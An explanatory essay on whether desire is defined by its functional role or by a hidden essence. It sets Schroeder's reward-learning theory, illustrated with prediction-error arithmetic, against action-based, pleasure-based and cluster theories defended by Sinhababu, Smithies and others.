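# Is desire defined by what it does or by a hidden essence?

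## What it means for desire to have a functional role or a hidden essence

Desire is the state of wanting something, such as a drink of water or the defeat of a rival team. It usually moves people to act, and getting what they want usually pleases them. Philosophers of mind disagree about which of these effects, if any, make a state a desire. On the most common view, to desire something is just to be disposed to act to get it. Timothy Schroeder argues that action and pleasure are only outward signs of desire, and that its real nature lies in the way people and animals learn from reward. Neil Sinhababu and others reply that a state is a desire because it causes action and pleasure.

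*Desire* (2009), Schroeder's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with a woman called Nora who wants tea. Typically, she will make herself a cup. If she can't have one right away, she will still feel the urge, and she will find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant. Her thoughts keep returning to tea, and tea seems to her a good idea. Her desire also directs her attention, so she notices a new tin on her boyfriend's kitchen counter.

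A less obvious effect is what psychologists call reward learning, in which a reward strengthens the mental dispositions that led to it and a punishment weakens them. If Nora wanders into an unfamiliar café and gets an excellent cup, she becomes a little more likely to turn down the same street the next time she is in that part of town, without ever deciding to. "Reward" is a technical term here for whatever sets off the strengthening, so Nora need not have earned it or even noticed it.

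These effects normally occur together, so people seldom have to decide which of them desire consists in. But some can occur without the others. A woman who craves a mango but has none at home may decide that the shop is too far. She still wants a mango, so wanting one can't consist in actually trying to get one, though it might consist in being ready to try. The same question arises for the other effects. Would Nora still want tea if the thought of it stirred no feeling in her, or if she lost every effect on the list except the learning? Any effect she could lose while still wanting tea merely accompanies her desire.

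### States that people define by what they do

Functionalism is one general answer to questions of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes it as the view that what makes a state a pain, a thought or a desire is its role in the system it belongs to, whatever the state consists of. A functional role is a pattern of causes and effects. For example, bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the pain to stop and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Functionalists define pain by a refined version of this list. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres might play the role. A Martian with a silicon chemistry would also be in pain if something quite different played it.

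David Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, used the example of a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Anyone who owns one knows what it is for the lock to be unlocked. Setting the combination puts the lock in that state, and a lock in that state opens with a gentle pull. If the owner takes the lock apart, she may find that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, which allows the lock to open. So in locks of this make, being unlocked is having the slots in line. She learns something about the mechanism, but she already knew what "unlocked" meant, and a lock that worked by magnets could be unlocked too.

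Desire fits this pattern easily. Nora's desire for tea is the state that causes her to fill the kettle, together with her belief that the kettle will give her hot water. Some functionalists would define desire entirely by truisms like that one. Others accept that scientists might discover the defining role. Memory researchers, for instance, might explain forgetting by the decay of a "memory trace", a process that stress affects in particular ways. This process isn't part of our common-sense view of memory, but the researchers still define it by what it does.

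A role in reward learning is a functional role of this second, scientific sort. On Schroeder's theory, any creature that represents things and learns from them in the right way has desires, whatever its body is made of. So he and Sinhababu disagree about which role defines desire, and about whether people already know that role from ordinary life or have to discover it, but not about whether desire is defined by function or physical makeup. In this dispute, "functional role" usually means the familiar role in action and feeling.

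### Water and the liquid on Twin Earth

In the lock example, the role decides which states count as being unlocked, and whatever is inside only fills that role. Hilary Putnam argued that many ordinary words work the other way round. *Is Semantics Possible?* (Putnam 1970) describes natural kinds as classes of things that matter for explanation, where a deeper mechanism holds together the usual distinguishing marks. Lemons normally have yellow peel and a tart taste, but a green lemon that never turns yellow is still a lemon, just as a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. Calling something a lemon suggests that it probably has the usual peel and taste, and that an "essential nature" it shares with other lemons accounts for them. Thinking about the word won't reveal that nature. Biologists found it in the chromosomes of lemons, and chemists found that acids share a tendency to donate protons.

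In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) supports the idea with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, where people even speak English. But the liquid they call "water" is not H2O. It has a long and complicated formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. It fills the lakes and seas and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water. In his longer treatment, *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam adds that it tastes like water and quenches thirst.

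Putnam says that XYZ, the liquid in the other planet's lakes, is not water. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that it was, and would correct themselves once they had analysed it. His answer doesn't depend on anyone knowing chemistry. He imagines two men in 1750, one on each planet, before people on either planet knew what the liquid in their lakes was made of. The men are exact duplicates in their thoughts and feelings, but the man on Earth was still talking about H2O when he said "water", and his double was talking about XYZ.

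Putnam starts from how someone might teach the word "water". A speaker points to a glass and says "this is water", meaning that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take any amount of scientific work. The taste and look of water help people pick out the sample, but its underlying structure determines what it is to be water. People can imagine evidence that would convince them that water isn't H2O. But given that water is H2O, lakes of XYZ in an imagined world would contain no water. On Putnam's view, then, people can conceive of things that aren't possible.

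Putnam calls the familiar picture that goes with a word its stereotype. Stripes are part of the stereotype of a tiger, and an English speaker who didn't know that tigers are striped would not count as knowing the word. Yet an albino tiger is a tiger, and if all tigers lost their stripes, they would still be tigers. The stereotype of water includes being clear, wet and good to drink. XYZ fits this stereotype perfectly but lacks water's hidden essence, the underlying nature that determines what belongs to the kind and that chemists had to discover.

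Putnam allowed that some words of this sort have no single hidden structure behind them. If the liquids people call "water" had turned out to share nothing important except their surface features, anything with enough of those features would have been water. "Jade" covers two chemically different minerals with the same texture. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, have a common underlying cause, while typical cases of others share only a cluster of symptoms. Anyone who wants to treat desire as Putnam treats water therefore has empirical work to do, since desire's familiar effects may have no single underlying structure.

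Some philosophers resist the argument even for water. Sinhababu does not share Putnam's intuition and thinks there is a possible world where water isn't H2O. Putnam himself became wary of the stronger claims about essence. He had at first linked his view with that of Saul Kripke, who held that things have such natures necessarily, but *Externalism without Essentialism* says he later tried to distance his view from Kripke's.

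### Wanting for its own sake, and wanting while asleep

Nora may want tea because she likes it, or only because she has to stay awake. In the second case her desire is instrumental, meaning that she wants the tea as a means to something else, and she will stop wanting it if she learns it is decaffeinated. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A person can want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he sleeps badly when she is in trouble. His desire is still intrinsic, because he does not want her welfare merely as a means.

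Instrumental desires are comparatively easy to explain. Someone wants to stay awake, believes that caffeine will help, and so comes to want caffeine. These explanations have to start from something the person already wants, so theories of the nature of desire concentrate on intrinsic desires.

Desires also differ in whether they are active at a given moment. Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he buys any. For most of that time he is asleep or thinking about other things, and his desire is a standing desire, one that persists while inactive. When he stops at a shop window to look at skates, it becomes occurrent, which means that it is playing some part in his mind at that moment. A person does not always act on an occurrent desire. For example, a man who gets up to make breakfast while thinking longingly of his bed has an occurrent desire to stay in it. A person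 can also be unaware of an occurrent desire, as when an unnoticed wish for a new inkstand might make someone clumsy enough to break the old one.

Some philosophers say that only occurrent desires are real, and that a standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that standing desires explain things in their own right. For example, a tin in the kitchen catches Nora's eye because she already wanted to know what tea was available, though she was not thinking about tea when she walked in. If that is right, a theory of desire has to identify something that a person still has while asleep. This is one reason such theories usually describe what a person is disposed to do, feel or learn, rather than what she is doing, feeling or learning now.

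### The two answers and how to test them

Schroeder (2004), in *Three Faces of Desire*, links desire to motivation, pleasure and reward, but treats reward as central. On his reward theory, to desire something intrinsically is for one's learning system to treat it as a reward. Nomy Arpaly developed the theory with him, and their book *In Praise of Desire* describes intrinsic desires as a natural kind, states of the brain that "contingently but commonly" cause impulses to act, along with many feelings and effects on attention. On this account, Nora's pull towards the kettle and her pleasure in the first sip are typical of her desire but don't define it, just as clarity and wetness are typical of water but don't define it.

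Sinhababu gives the opposing answer in a 2005 blog post, *Is "desire" a natural kind term?*, signed Neil the Ethical Werewolf. He supposes for the sake of argument that the human reward system explains all the motivation and pleasure that people attribute to desire. He still argues that motivation and pleasure are essential to desire, which "wears its essence on its sleeve". Other philosophers who define desire by its familiar effects disagree about which ones matter. Some choose action alone, some choose pleasure, and others prefer a cluster theory, on which a desire is a state that has enough of the features typical of desire.

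A necessary condition for being a certain kind of thing is one that everything of that kind must meet, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees membership. Being a mammal is necessary for being a dog but not sufficient, since cats are mammals too. Being a poodle is sufficient but not necessary. A philosopher who states what desire is, in the way that chemists state that water is H2O, offers a condition meant to be both necessary and sufficient, so a single clear counterexample to either half refutes the statement.

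| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Reward learning is necessary for desire | A creature that wants things but cannot learn from reward |
| Reward learning is sufficient for desire | A creature that learns from reward but wants nothing |
| A disposition to act is necessary for desire | Someone who wants a thing and has no disposition to pursue it |
| A disposition to act is sufficient for desire | Someone with a disposition to pursue a thing he does not want |

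"Necessary" here means more than "always present". In a stock example that Putnam mentions, the creatures with hearts are the same ones that have kidneys, but having a kidney is no part of what it is to have a heart. Likewise, even if every human who wanted anything also learned from reward, the learning might be part of wanting or might only accompany it. Philosophers therefore consider imagined creatures as well as real patients and laboratory animals. Sinhababu's post describes one imagined creature for each of the first two claims in the table.

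Cluster theories are harder to test in this way. Goldman (2017), in *What desires are, and are not*, lists criteria that are together sufficient for a paradigm case of desire, but no single criterion is necessary or sufficient for desiring. A desire that lacks one of them is therefore not a counterexample to his theory. Critics usually object that such theories are vague about how many features are enough.

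Even a well-built counterexample may not settle the question, because the two sides may agree on every detail of an imagined creature and still disagree about whether it wants anything. Philosophers use the neutral term "conative state" for any state that pushes towards action, whether or not it counts as a desire. If a creature acts and feels much as people do but cannot learn from reward, both sides can agree that it has conative states. Sinhababu would call them desires. A defender of the reward theory can reply that they only resemble desires, as XYZ resembles water without being water.

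## Schroeder's theory that desire is what drives reward learning

Schroeder developed his theory from an idea of Fred Dretske's, who supervised his doctoral dissertation. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is about how wants and beliefs can explain anything a body does. When a man goes into the kitchen, his friends may say that he wanted a drink and thought there was one in there. A physiologist may say that nerve impulses made his leg muscles contract. As Lockery and Stich describe Dretske's worry, if her account is complete, biology seems to leave nothing for psychology to explain.

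Dretske answered that psychology explains how the man's nervous system came to send those impulses. On earlier occasions he was thirsty, saw the kitchen door, went through it and found a drink. Each drink strengthened the connection between seeing the door and going through it, so seeing the door now sets his legs moving. But drinks had this effect only because he wanted them. If he had wanted solitude, an empty kitchen would have strengthened the connection and a drink would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held that a person's desires determine which outcomes drive reward learning, but he did not develop this into a complete theory of desire. Schroeder did, by proposing that driving reward learning is all there is to desiring something.

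### The definition in 2004 and in 2014

Vlaovic (2006) quotes the definition from *Three Faces of Desire* in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, a thesis that Schroeder supervised. To want something intrinsically is to be able to represent it, in perception or in thought, and to use that ability to "constitute" it as a reward. Something is a reward for a creature if the creature's representations of it tend to contribute to the reinforcement signal that drives reward learning. Suppose Nora wants tea for its own sake. When she tastes tea, or just realises that she has some, her representation of the tea tends to add to that signal. The definition isn't circular, because learning theorists can define the signal without mentioning desire.

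Schroeder has a broad notion of representation. A state counts if it is about something, belongs to a part of the brain concerned with perception or thought, and can send output to the reward system, which produces the learning signal. Conscious thoughts qualify, and so do the states that the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, uses to keep track of blood sugar.

Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* counts aversion as a kind of intrinsic desire. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *The Reward System Theory of Desire* (2018) quotes their definitions, on which to have an appetite for something is to constitute it as a reward, and to have an aversion to it is to constitute it as a punishment. Arpaly and Schroeder also restate the theory in terms of the reward system. To desire something intrinsically is for this system to respond to representations of it in a way that "directly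 increases the chance" of a positive learning signal.

Schroeder thinks that an aversion to something differs from a desire for its absence. Vlaovic illustrates this with two voters. Smith desires that a Republican candidate not take office, and Jones is averse to the candidate's taking office. If the candidate loses, Smith will feel joy and Jones will feel relief. If the candidate wins, Smith will be disappointed and Jones will be anxious. Vlaovic isn't sure that ordinary thinking makes this distinction. The scientific evidence was also weaker for aversion than for appetite. Schroeder conceded in 2004 that nobody had identified a punishment centre in the brain on evidence as good as that for a reward centre. The leading contender for a punishment centre was the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that release serotonin.

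Schroeder supports the link between reward and desire partly by appealing to common sense. People reward someone by giving her what she wants, and they often fail because they give her what they would have liked themselves. In one of Vlaovic's examples, a woman wants her country to depend less on foreign oil, so a year's free use of a fuel-hungry luxury car is no reward to her. What rewards a person therefore seems to be what she desires. Schroeder argues that if learning theory reveals the nature of reward, it also reveals the nature of desire.

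Leonard Katz, who reviewed the 2004 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this argument conflates two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person has earned or consciously worked for, and it changes what she does later by leading her to expect another. In the psychologists' sense, a reward requires neither merit nor foresight. A 1948 experiment by B. F. Skinner, which Tan describes in *Can machines have desires?*, shows how much the two senses can differ. Skinner fed caged pigeons at regular intervals whatever they did. One bird took to circling its cage and another to thrusting its head into a corner, because those movements had happened to come just before the food. Katz's objection weakens the argument from everyday talk about rewards, but it doesn't affect Schroeder's other main argument, from neuroscience, that the reward system is the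 common cause of the action and pleasure that people associate with desire.

### How a reward changes what someone expects

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) quotes Arpaly and Schroeder's example of reward learning. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, sees his more experienced partner approach and steps backward to match. His partner smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then the smile was a reward. The signal makes him more likely to step backward the next time he sees a partner approach. A neutral signal would leave this disposition unchanged, and a negative signal would weaken it.

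The reward theory implies that Juan wanted his partner to smile. Pober suggests that Juan wanted the smile as an instance of something more general, such as his partner's approval. Arpaly and Schroeder call this a realizer desire, meaning a desire for something that would count as a case of what one wants intrinsically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to be civil and tolerant, and therefore wants not to yell at a drunken reveller outside his window. Keeping quiet is a way of being civil rather than a means to it.

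How much Juan learns from a smile depends on how far he expected it. If his partner smiled after every step, one more smile would have little to teach him. Learning theorists express this with a quantity called the prediction error:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

A positive error produces a positive learning signal, an error of zero produces a neutral one, and a negative error produces a negative one. The expectation then moves towards what actually happened:

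new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far a single experience shifts the expectation. Suppose each smile is worth 1 to Juan, he starts by expecting nothing, and his learning rate is 0.2.

| Smile | Reward expected | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
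| Third | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |

After ten smiles the expectation is about 0.89, and further smiles hardly change it. If his partner had failed to smile on the fourth occasion, the error would have been −0.488 and the expectation would have fallen to about 0.39. Arpaly and Schroeder call the learning system's expectations "visceral" and contrast them with "intellectual" ones, because the two can differ. Juan might be quite certain of a smile long before his visceral expectation is as high.

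The arithmetic also shows why Schroeder wrote that representations of a reward *contribute* to the signal, not that they always produce one. By the hundredth smile the error is almost zero, yet Juan may want his partner's approval as much as ever. The smile still adds 1 to the calculation, but his expectation cancels nearly all of it. If a cup of tea is worth 0.6 to Nora and her learning system predicted 1, the tea produces a negative signal even though she wanted it.

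### How a cue comes to trigger the signal

So far the calculation has compared a reward with an expectation at a single moment. But rewards often have warning signs, and a creature can learn more if its learning system responds to those as well. Schroeder therefore relies on a version that compares successive moments. As Vlaovic reports it, the signal reflects the difference between what the creature now receives and expects and what it was expecting a moment before:

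prediction error = reward received now + future reward expected now − reward expected a moment ago

In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues that Pober describes, monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. In a simplified version, an animal has not yet connected the light with the juice, the juice is worth 1, and the learning rate is again 0.2. On the first trial, the light doesn't change what the animal expects. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0, or 1, and the expectation that goes with the light rises to 0.2.

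On the second trial the light comes on without warning, and the animal goes from expecting nothing to expecting 0.2. The error at that moment is 0 + 0.2 − 0, so the light now triggers a small signal. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.2, which is 0.8. On the third trial the errors are 0.36 at the light and 0.64 at the juice. Eventually nearly all of the signal comes with the light. If the light then comes on and no juice follows, the error when the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1.

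A trained animal's reward system thus responds to the light much as it first responded to the juice. The word "directly" in the 2014 definition helps to avoid the strange conclusion that the animal wants the light for its own sake. The light affects the signal only by raising the animal's expectation of juice, and would gradually lose its effect if juice stopped following it. On Katz's summary of the 2004 theory, a representation counts as an intrinsic desire only if it can keep contributing to reward signals independently of its association with representations of other things. In the formula, what the animal intrinsically desires determines the reward received, while the light affects only the reward expected. Pober thinks that this is backwards and that desires belong on the side of expectation.

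### What is still there during sleep

Schroeder identifies a desire with a way in which the creature's brain is organised, not with the learning signal itself. Nora's capacity to represent tea is connected to her reward system so that, if she represents herself as having tea, this will contribute to the signal. The connection is there while she sleeps, and would be there even if she never had tea again. If a desire were the signal itself, people in dreamless sleep would want nothing, and Nora would stop wanting tea as soon as the signal died away.

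Pober compares this arrangement to a light bulb with a switch. Representing tea is like flicking the switch, the learning signal is like the light coming on, and the desire is like the bulb, which stays in its socket whether or not anyone turns it on. He adds that such a desire is not strictly a disposition, though it may underlie one, as a glass's molecular structure underlies its tendency to break.

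As Katz points out, this has the odd consequence that desires are never themselves conscious. Nora can be conscious of an urge to fill the kettle, the thought of tea and the pleasure it gives her, but on Schroeder's theory these are effects of her desire or things that accompany it. Vlaovic also reports Schroeder's view that intrinsic desires are never fleeting. A sudden whim must therefore be something else, perhaps an instrumental or realizer desire that derives from an intrinsic desire the person has had for some time.

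### What the theory leaves out and what it gains

A learning signal also affects what a creature does and feels at the time. In people, it reaches the parts of the brain that control movement and the parts that underlie pleasure. So the same system that makes Nora more likely to turn onto a certain street next month can also move her towards the kettle now and make the first sip pleasant. It directs her attention in much the same way.

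Schroeder takes only the learning to be essential, so a creature could want sunny days, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, without feeling good about them or bad about cloudy ones. It might do nothing to bring a sunny day about and have no inclination to jump for joy when one came, as long as it represented sunny days and learned from them in the right way. Schroeder concedes that this "can be hard to swallow", and that learning-based theories have the least initial plausibility of any, since nobody acquires the idea of desire by being taught about reward learning. In a passage that Koi quotes in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder similarly admit that unconsciously responding to something as a reward "does not sound very much like intrinsically desiring" it. They answer that people sometimes discover surprising facts about familiar things. They can give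 this answer only if the word "desire" works the way Putnam thought "water" does.

Separating desire from its familiar effects has the advantage that its strength can stay constant while they vary. For Arpaly and Schroeder, a desire is strong if its object contributes a lot to the overall learning signal, by adding a large number to the reward received in the formula. How much someone learns on a particular occasion is a poor guide to the desire's strength, because it also depends on what he expected.

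Schroeder's example in the encyclopedia is his desire for the welfare of a child called Cecilia. He may be more ready to help her when he is cheerful or wide awake than when he is low or sleepy. The thought of a dog biting her may upset him more than the thought of her catching chicken pox, even if he thinks the two would harm her about equally. But it would be strange to say that he cares less about her welfare whenever he is sleepy. Someone who defines the strength of a desire by readiness to act, or by the intensity of a feeling, has trouble avoiding that conclusion. Schroeder can say that his desire is as strong as before and that tiredness only interferes with its effects.

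Schroeder acknowledges that cluster theorists can say much the same, because they do not tie a desire's strength to any single effect. His own version also depends on the empirical assumption that a desire's contribution to the learning signal is steadier than the actions and feelings it produces. If he learned less from good news about Cecilia when he was tired, he would face the same puzzle as his rivals.

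Arpaly and Schroeder again distinguish a desire's strength from its effects when they argue that an addict's desire for a drug is not as strong as his behaviour suggests. One would expect their theory to imply that the desire is enormously strong, because addictive drugs stimulate the learning signal artificially and an addict may go to extraordinary lengths to get them. But they attribute much of his behaviour to habit, and argue that the drug leads his reward system to expect so much that his cravings outgrow his desire. The reviewer of their book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagrees. He thinks a craving is what a strong desire becomes when it goes unsatisfied, and sees no reason to think that an addict's cravings are out of proportion. To settle the matter on their own terms, Arpaly and Schroeder would have to separate what the addict's representation of the drug contributes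 to the signal from what the chemical does to it directly, and neither his actions nor his feelings would show this.

### The child who wants a roll

Appetite for food is a harder case than concern for a child's welfare, because the desire seems to come and go. A hungry child reaches for a bread roll before lunch and pushes the same roll away afterwards. Schroeder thinks intrinsic desires are stable, so he cannot easily treat the child's desire for food as one of them. Late in *Three Faces of Desire* he classes desires for food as merely instrumental and traces them to unconscious intrinsic desires for homeostasis, the body's balance. Parts of the hypothalamus monitor blood sugar, salt and other quantities and help keep each near a certain level. On this account, the child intrinsically desires that his body be at those levels, and he wants the roll as a means of getting there.

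Katz thinks this goes too far. Schroeder began the book with desires for food as paradigm examples of desire, and a child who reaches for a roll surely doesn't want to eat it only for the sake of his blood sugar. Katz grants that the hypothalamus may well have the function of responding to the body's needs, but he thinks Schroeder turns this fact about a part of the brain into an account of what the child himself wants.

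Schroeder could give a more natural account by treating the child's desire for the roll as a realizer desire. In his encyclopedia entry he suggests that some intrinsic desires may be innate, such as desires for pleasure, for gentle touches and for adequate nutrition. Eating the roll is one way of being fed, just as a smile is one way of showing approval. The child could then want the roll as food, and not as a means to some later state of his blood. His desire for nourishment could also last all day, while his desire for this roll would lapse once he had eaten enough at lunch. This is closer to the way a hungry child seems to think, but it still makes his desire for the roll depend on a more general desire for nourishment. Katz could reply that the child simply wants to eat the roll.

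Schroeder could also accept that the child wants to eat for its own sake and that this desire grows and shrinks with the child's hunger. If eating contributes more to the learning signal before lunch than after it, then by his definition the desire is stronger before lunch. He would have to give up the claim that intrinsic desires are stable, and with it the reason for treating hunger as a desire for bodily balance, but he could still hold that to desire something is for it to drive reward learning.

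## Theories that define desire by action, pleasure or a cluster of effects

Most of Schroeder's opponents define desire by effects that people know from ordinary life. This makes it easy to explain how a child can understand the word "want" without having heard of reward learning. But these opponents have to decide which effects to include. A definition too loose will count tics and bad habits as desires, and one too strict will exclude some obvious desires.

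### From a stutter to a biological function

According to the simplest action-based theory, to desire something is just to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman with a stutter. She is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering, so by this definition she wants to stutter.

Nora fills the kettle because she thinks it will give her hot water for tea, and she would use a saucepan if she learned that the kettle was broken. The woman's stutter doesn't depend on any belief about how to produce one. Action theorists therefore usually say that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Michael Smith defends a theory of this sort in *The Moral Problem* (1994).

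Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. So no action reveals a desire by itself. A man who opens a fridge may want a beer and think there is one inside, or he may want to know whether the light still works. Declan Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, calls Stalnaker's theory pure because it makes motivation both necessary and sufficient for desire. He calls Smith's impure, meaning that it makes motivation necessary but allows desire to have other essential effects, such as pleasure.

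Dennis Stampe argued that adding belief was not enough. In tennis, a player who misses two serves in a row commits a double fault and loses the point. A nervous player may believe that serving a certain way will make her double fault, and that belief may itself make her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will cause a double fault, though she doesn't want one. An action theorist could answer that she isn't disposed to take *whatever* actions she thinks would have this result. If she believed that closing her eyes would cause a double fault, she would keep them open. But Stampe could reply by imagining a player whose dread drives her to use every method she thinks of, and it is far from obvious that even she would want to double fault.

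Ruth Millikan and David Papineau deal with such cases by appealing to biological function. On this view, desires are states whose function is to produce actions that satisfy them. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but only pumping is their function, because pumping kept earlier animals alive and so explains why there are hearts today. Similarly, a belief about double faults may sometimes cause one, but that isn't the function of such beliefs. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, and a state could likewise be a desire without disposing anyone to act.

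With this repair, whether a state is a desire depends on the history of the creatures that have it, and neither Nora nor anyone watching her can discover that history from what she does and feels. An action theorist who accepts the repair can no longer say that the familiar effects are all there is to desire.

Smith also tried to say how desires differ from beliefs. On his account, a belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the believer sees that it isn't, while a desire for rain tends to survive and disposes the person to make it rain. In his doctoral dissertation, *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) tests the part about survival with two imagined species. The Fainthearted act and feel much as people do, except that they lose their motivation as soon as they see that they lack what they were after. The Imaginers keep picturing a situation after they see that it isn't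 real, but they never act, and they feel neither pleasure nor displeasure. Sinhababu thinks the Fainthearted obviously have desires and the Imaginers' states are clearly not desires. The Fainthearted count against Smith's wording, but the Imaginers are less of a problem because his definition also includes a disposition to act.

Some people seem to desire things that no action could achieve. Schroeder's examples are an ancient Greek mathematician who wants pi to be a rational number, and a man who wants a committee to decide in his favour without any intervention from him. The usual reply is that these people would act if they had suitable beliefs. If the mathematician thought that sacrificing an ox would make pi rational, he might well sacrifice one. Sinhababu makes the same reply about the committee. The man would act if he were confused enough to believe that, by influencing the committee,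 he could bring about a decision free of his influence.

Sinhababu thinks the committee example does show that a link with action is not sufficient for desire. Suppose wanting something only requires acting whenever one believes that acting would bring it about. No rational man believes he can act to make the committee sentence him to death without his intervention. He therefore never fails to act on such a belief, so he meets the condition and would count as wanting the committee to sentence him to death. An action theorist can avoid this result by requiring a real disposition to act, which takes more than never failing to act. Similarly, a steel bar that nobody ever strikes has never failed to shatter when struck, but it isn't fragile.

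### Pleasure in having and pleasure in imagining

Suppose two parents go to a school meeting, one because she looks forward to it and the other only because he thinks he ought to go. Both do what they believe will get them there, so an action theorist has trouble explaining why only the first seems to want to go. The theorist can reply that the second parent must have some desire too, perhaps to do his duty, because judging that something is good never moves anyone by itself. Other philosophers take such cases to show that desire depends on pleasure. On the simplest version of their theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so and displeasure in its seeming not to be. Galen Strawson supports a theory of this kind by imagining creatures that have feelings about the weather but cannot act.

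Most desires produce no feeling most of the time. Smith points out that a father may for years want his children to do well and only occasionally feel that desire, and that people who jot something down are not usually aware of any emotion behind it. Sinhababu replies that the disposition to feel something needs a trigger. The father will feel something if he pictures his children in trouble, and the writer may feel a moment's frustration if his only pen runs out of ink.

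Depression is a harder case for pleasure theories. Schroeder describes a man who has lost both parents and a job that mattered to him, and who now takes only slight pleasure in his wife's successes. Few people would conclude that he cares less about her. A pleasure theorist can say that depression blocks his disposition to feel pleasure without removing it, much as packing paper stops a fragile glass from breaking. Smithies gives this answer for a depressed woman who feels nothing as she watches a game but asks the bartender not to change the channel. He concedes to Schroeder that it is hard to explain what makes a disposition blocked rather than lost, but this is a problem for anyone who talks about dispositions.

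Schroeder also objects that pleasure theories are circular, because pleasure itself has to be explained in terms of desire. On his account, to be pleased is to represent one's desires as better satisfied than one expected. Sinhababu rejects this account. A diner who orders his favourite dessert may be certain that it is coming and still enjoy eating it, and a woman who gets a tattoo feels pain even though she expected it and wanted the result. Schroeder answers that one of the brain's systems of expectation adjusts very slowly, so the dessert still exceeds what this system predicted. Sinhababu calls this answer ad hoc. If Sinhababu is right about the dessert, pleasure theorists can avoid the charge of circularity, but they still need an account of pleasure that doesn't mention desire.

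Smithies treats pleasure as basic. His theory, in a paper forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, connects desire with imagination instead of belief. He gives the example of Charlotte, who once saw an unusual sport called bossaball on television and wants to see it again. She is attracted by not knowing whether she ever will, and if she became sure either way, she would lose all interest. So she isn't disposed to be pleased when she believes that her desire will be satisfied, or displeased when she believes that it won't. But she now enjoys imagining the game. Smithies concludes that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines having it, or displeasure in what one imagines when one imagines not having it. On his theory, a stronger desire involves greater pleasure.

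The pleasure has to be in the thing imagined. If a quirk of a man's nerves made his toes tingle pleasantly whenever he imagined rain, that wouldn't mean he wanted rain. Similarly, someone may enjoy picturing the scenes in a horror film without wanting to live through them, because she enjoys the mild fear and not the events.

Smithies argues that his theory explains how people know what they want. A host has to ask a friend, or watch what she does, to find out whether she would like another glass of wine, but he can find out whether he wants one himself by imagining it and noticing how the thought feels. On the action-based theory, he would have to work out from this feeling, or from something else, how he is disposed to behave. Sinhababu agrees that people can discover their desires by imagining things, but he takes the pleasure to be evidence of a state that also moves them to act. This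 fits the fact that people can be wrong about their desires, for instance through wishful thinking about what they would like to want. Smithies would say that, on Sinhababu's view, people could know how they feel without knowing what they want.

Smithies's theory has awkward consequences for unpleasant errands. In an example from Fred Feldman, Bob wants beer, but his car has broken down and he must walk a long way to the shop in the hot sun. It seems natural to say that Bob wants to take the walk, though the thought gives him no joy. Smithies replies that Bob may take pleasure in the walk as a means to the beer. He might show this by being glad to find a way around a parade blocking his route. If Bob takes no pleasure in the walk even as a means, Smithies says that he walks without wanting to, because his desire for beer and his belief that he can get it at the shop are enough to move him.

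Smithies also holds that a creature with no imagination could have likes and dislikes but no desires. He thinks many animals can picture what they want, so his theory denies desires only to very simple ones. But on his theory, an animal that searched for food and enjoyed eating it would not want food if it could not imagine food in its absence. Action theorists avoid this difficulty because they can say the animal wants food, provided it has something like beliefs about where to search.

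### Sinhababu's two requirements

Sinhababu refuses to choose between action and pleasure. Sinhababu (2005), in *What desire is*, a post on a philosophy blog, proposed two conditions, each necessary and the two together sufficient:

1. Whenever a person who desires B is actively thinking that some action A would achieve it, she will do A.
2. Her desire for B is also tied to her feelings in one or more of these ways:
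   - She is somewhat pleased when B comes to seem more likely.
   - She is somewhat displeased when B comes to seem less likely.
   - Picturing B vividly gives her some pleasure.
   - Picturing vividly something that rules B out gives her some displeasure.

He included the second condition because of the Neutrals, imagined creatures that behave exactly like people but never feel pleasure or displeasure.

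Readers soon found counterexamples to the first condition. One wanted to be rich and believed he could do so by killing Sinhababu and taking all his money, but had no plans to do it. Another pointed out that people procrastinate, and that they may believe they can't perform an action. Sinhababu replaced "she will do A" with "she is motivated to do A", and added that people do whatever they are most motivated to do. The first reader could then have some motivation to commit murder but far more not to.

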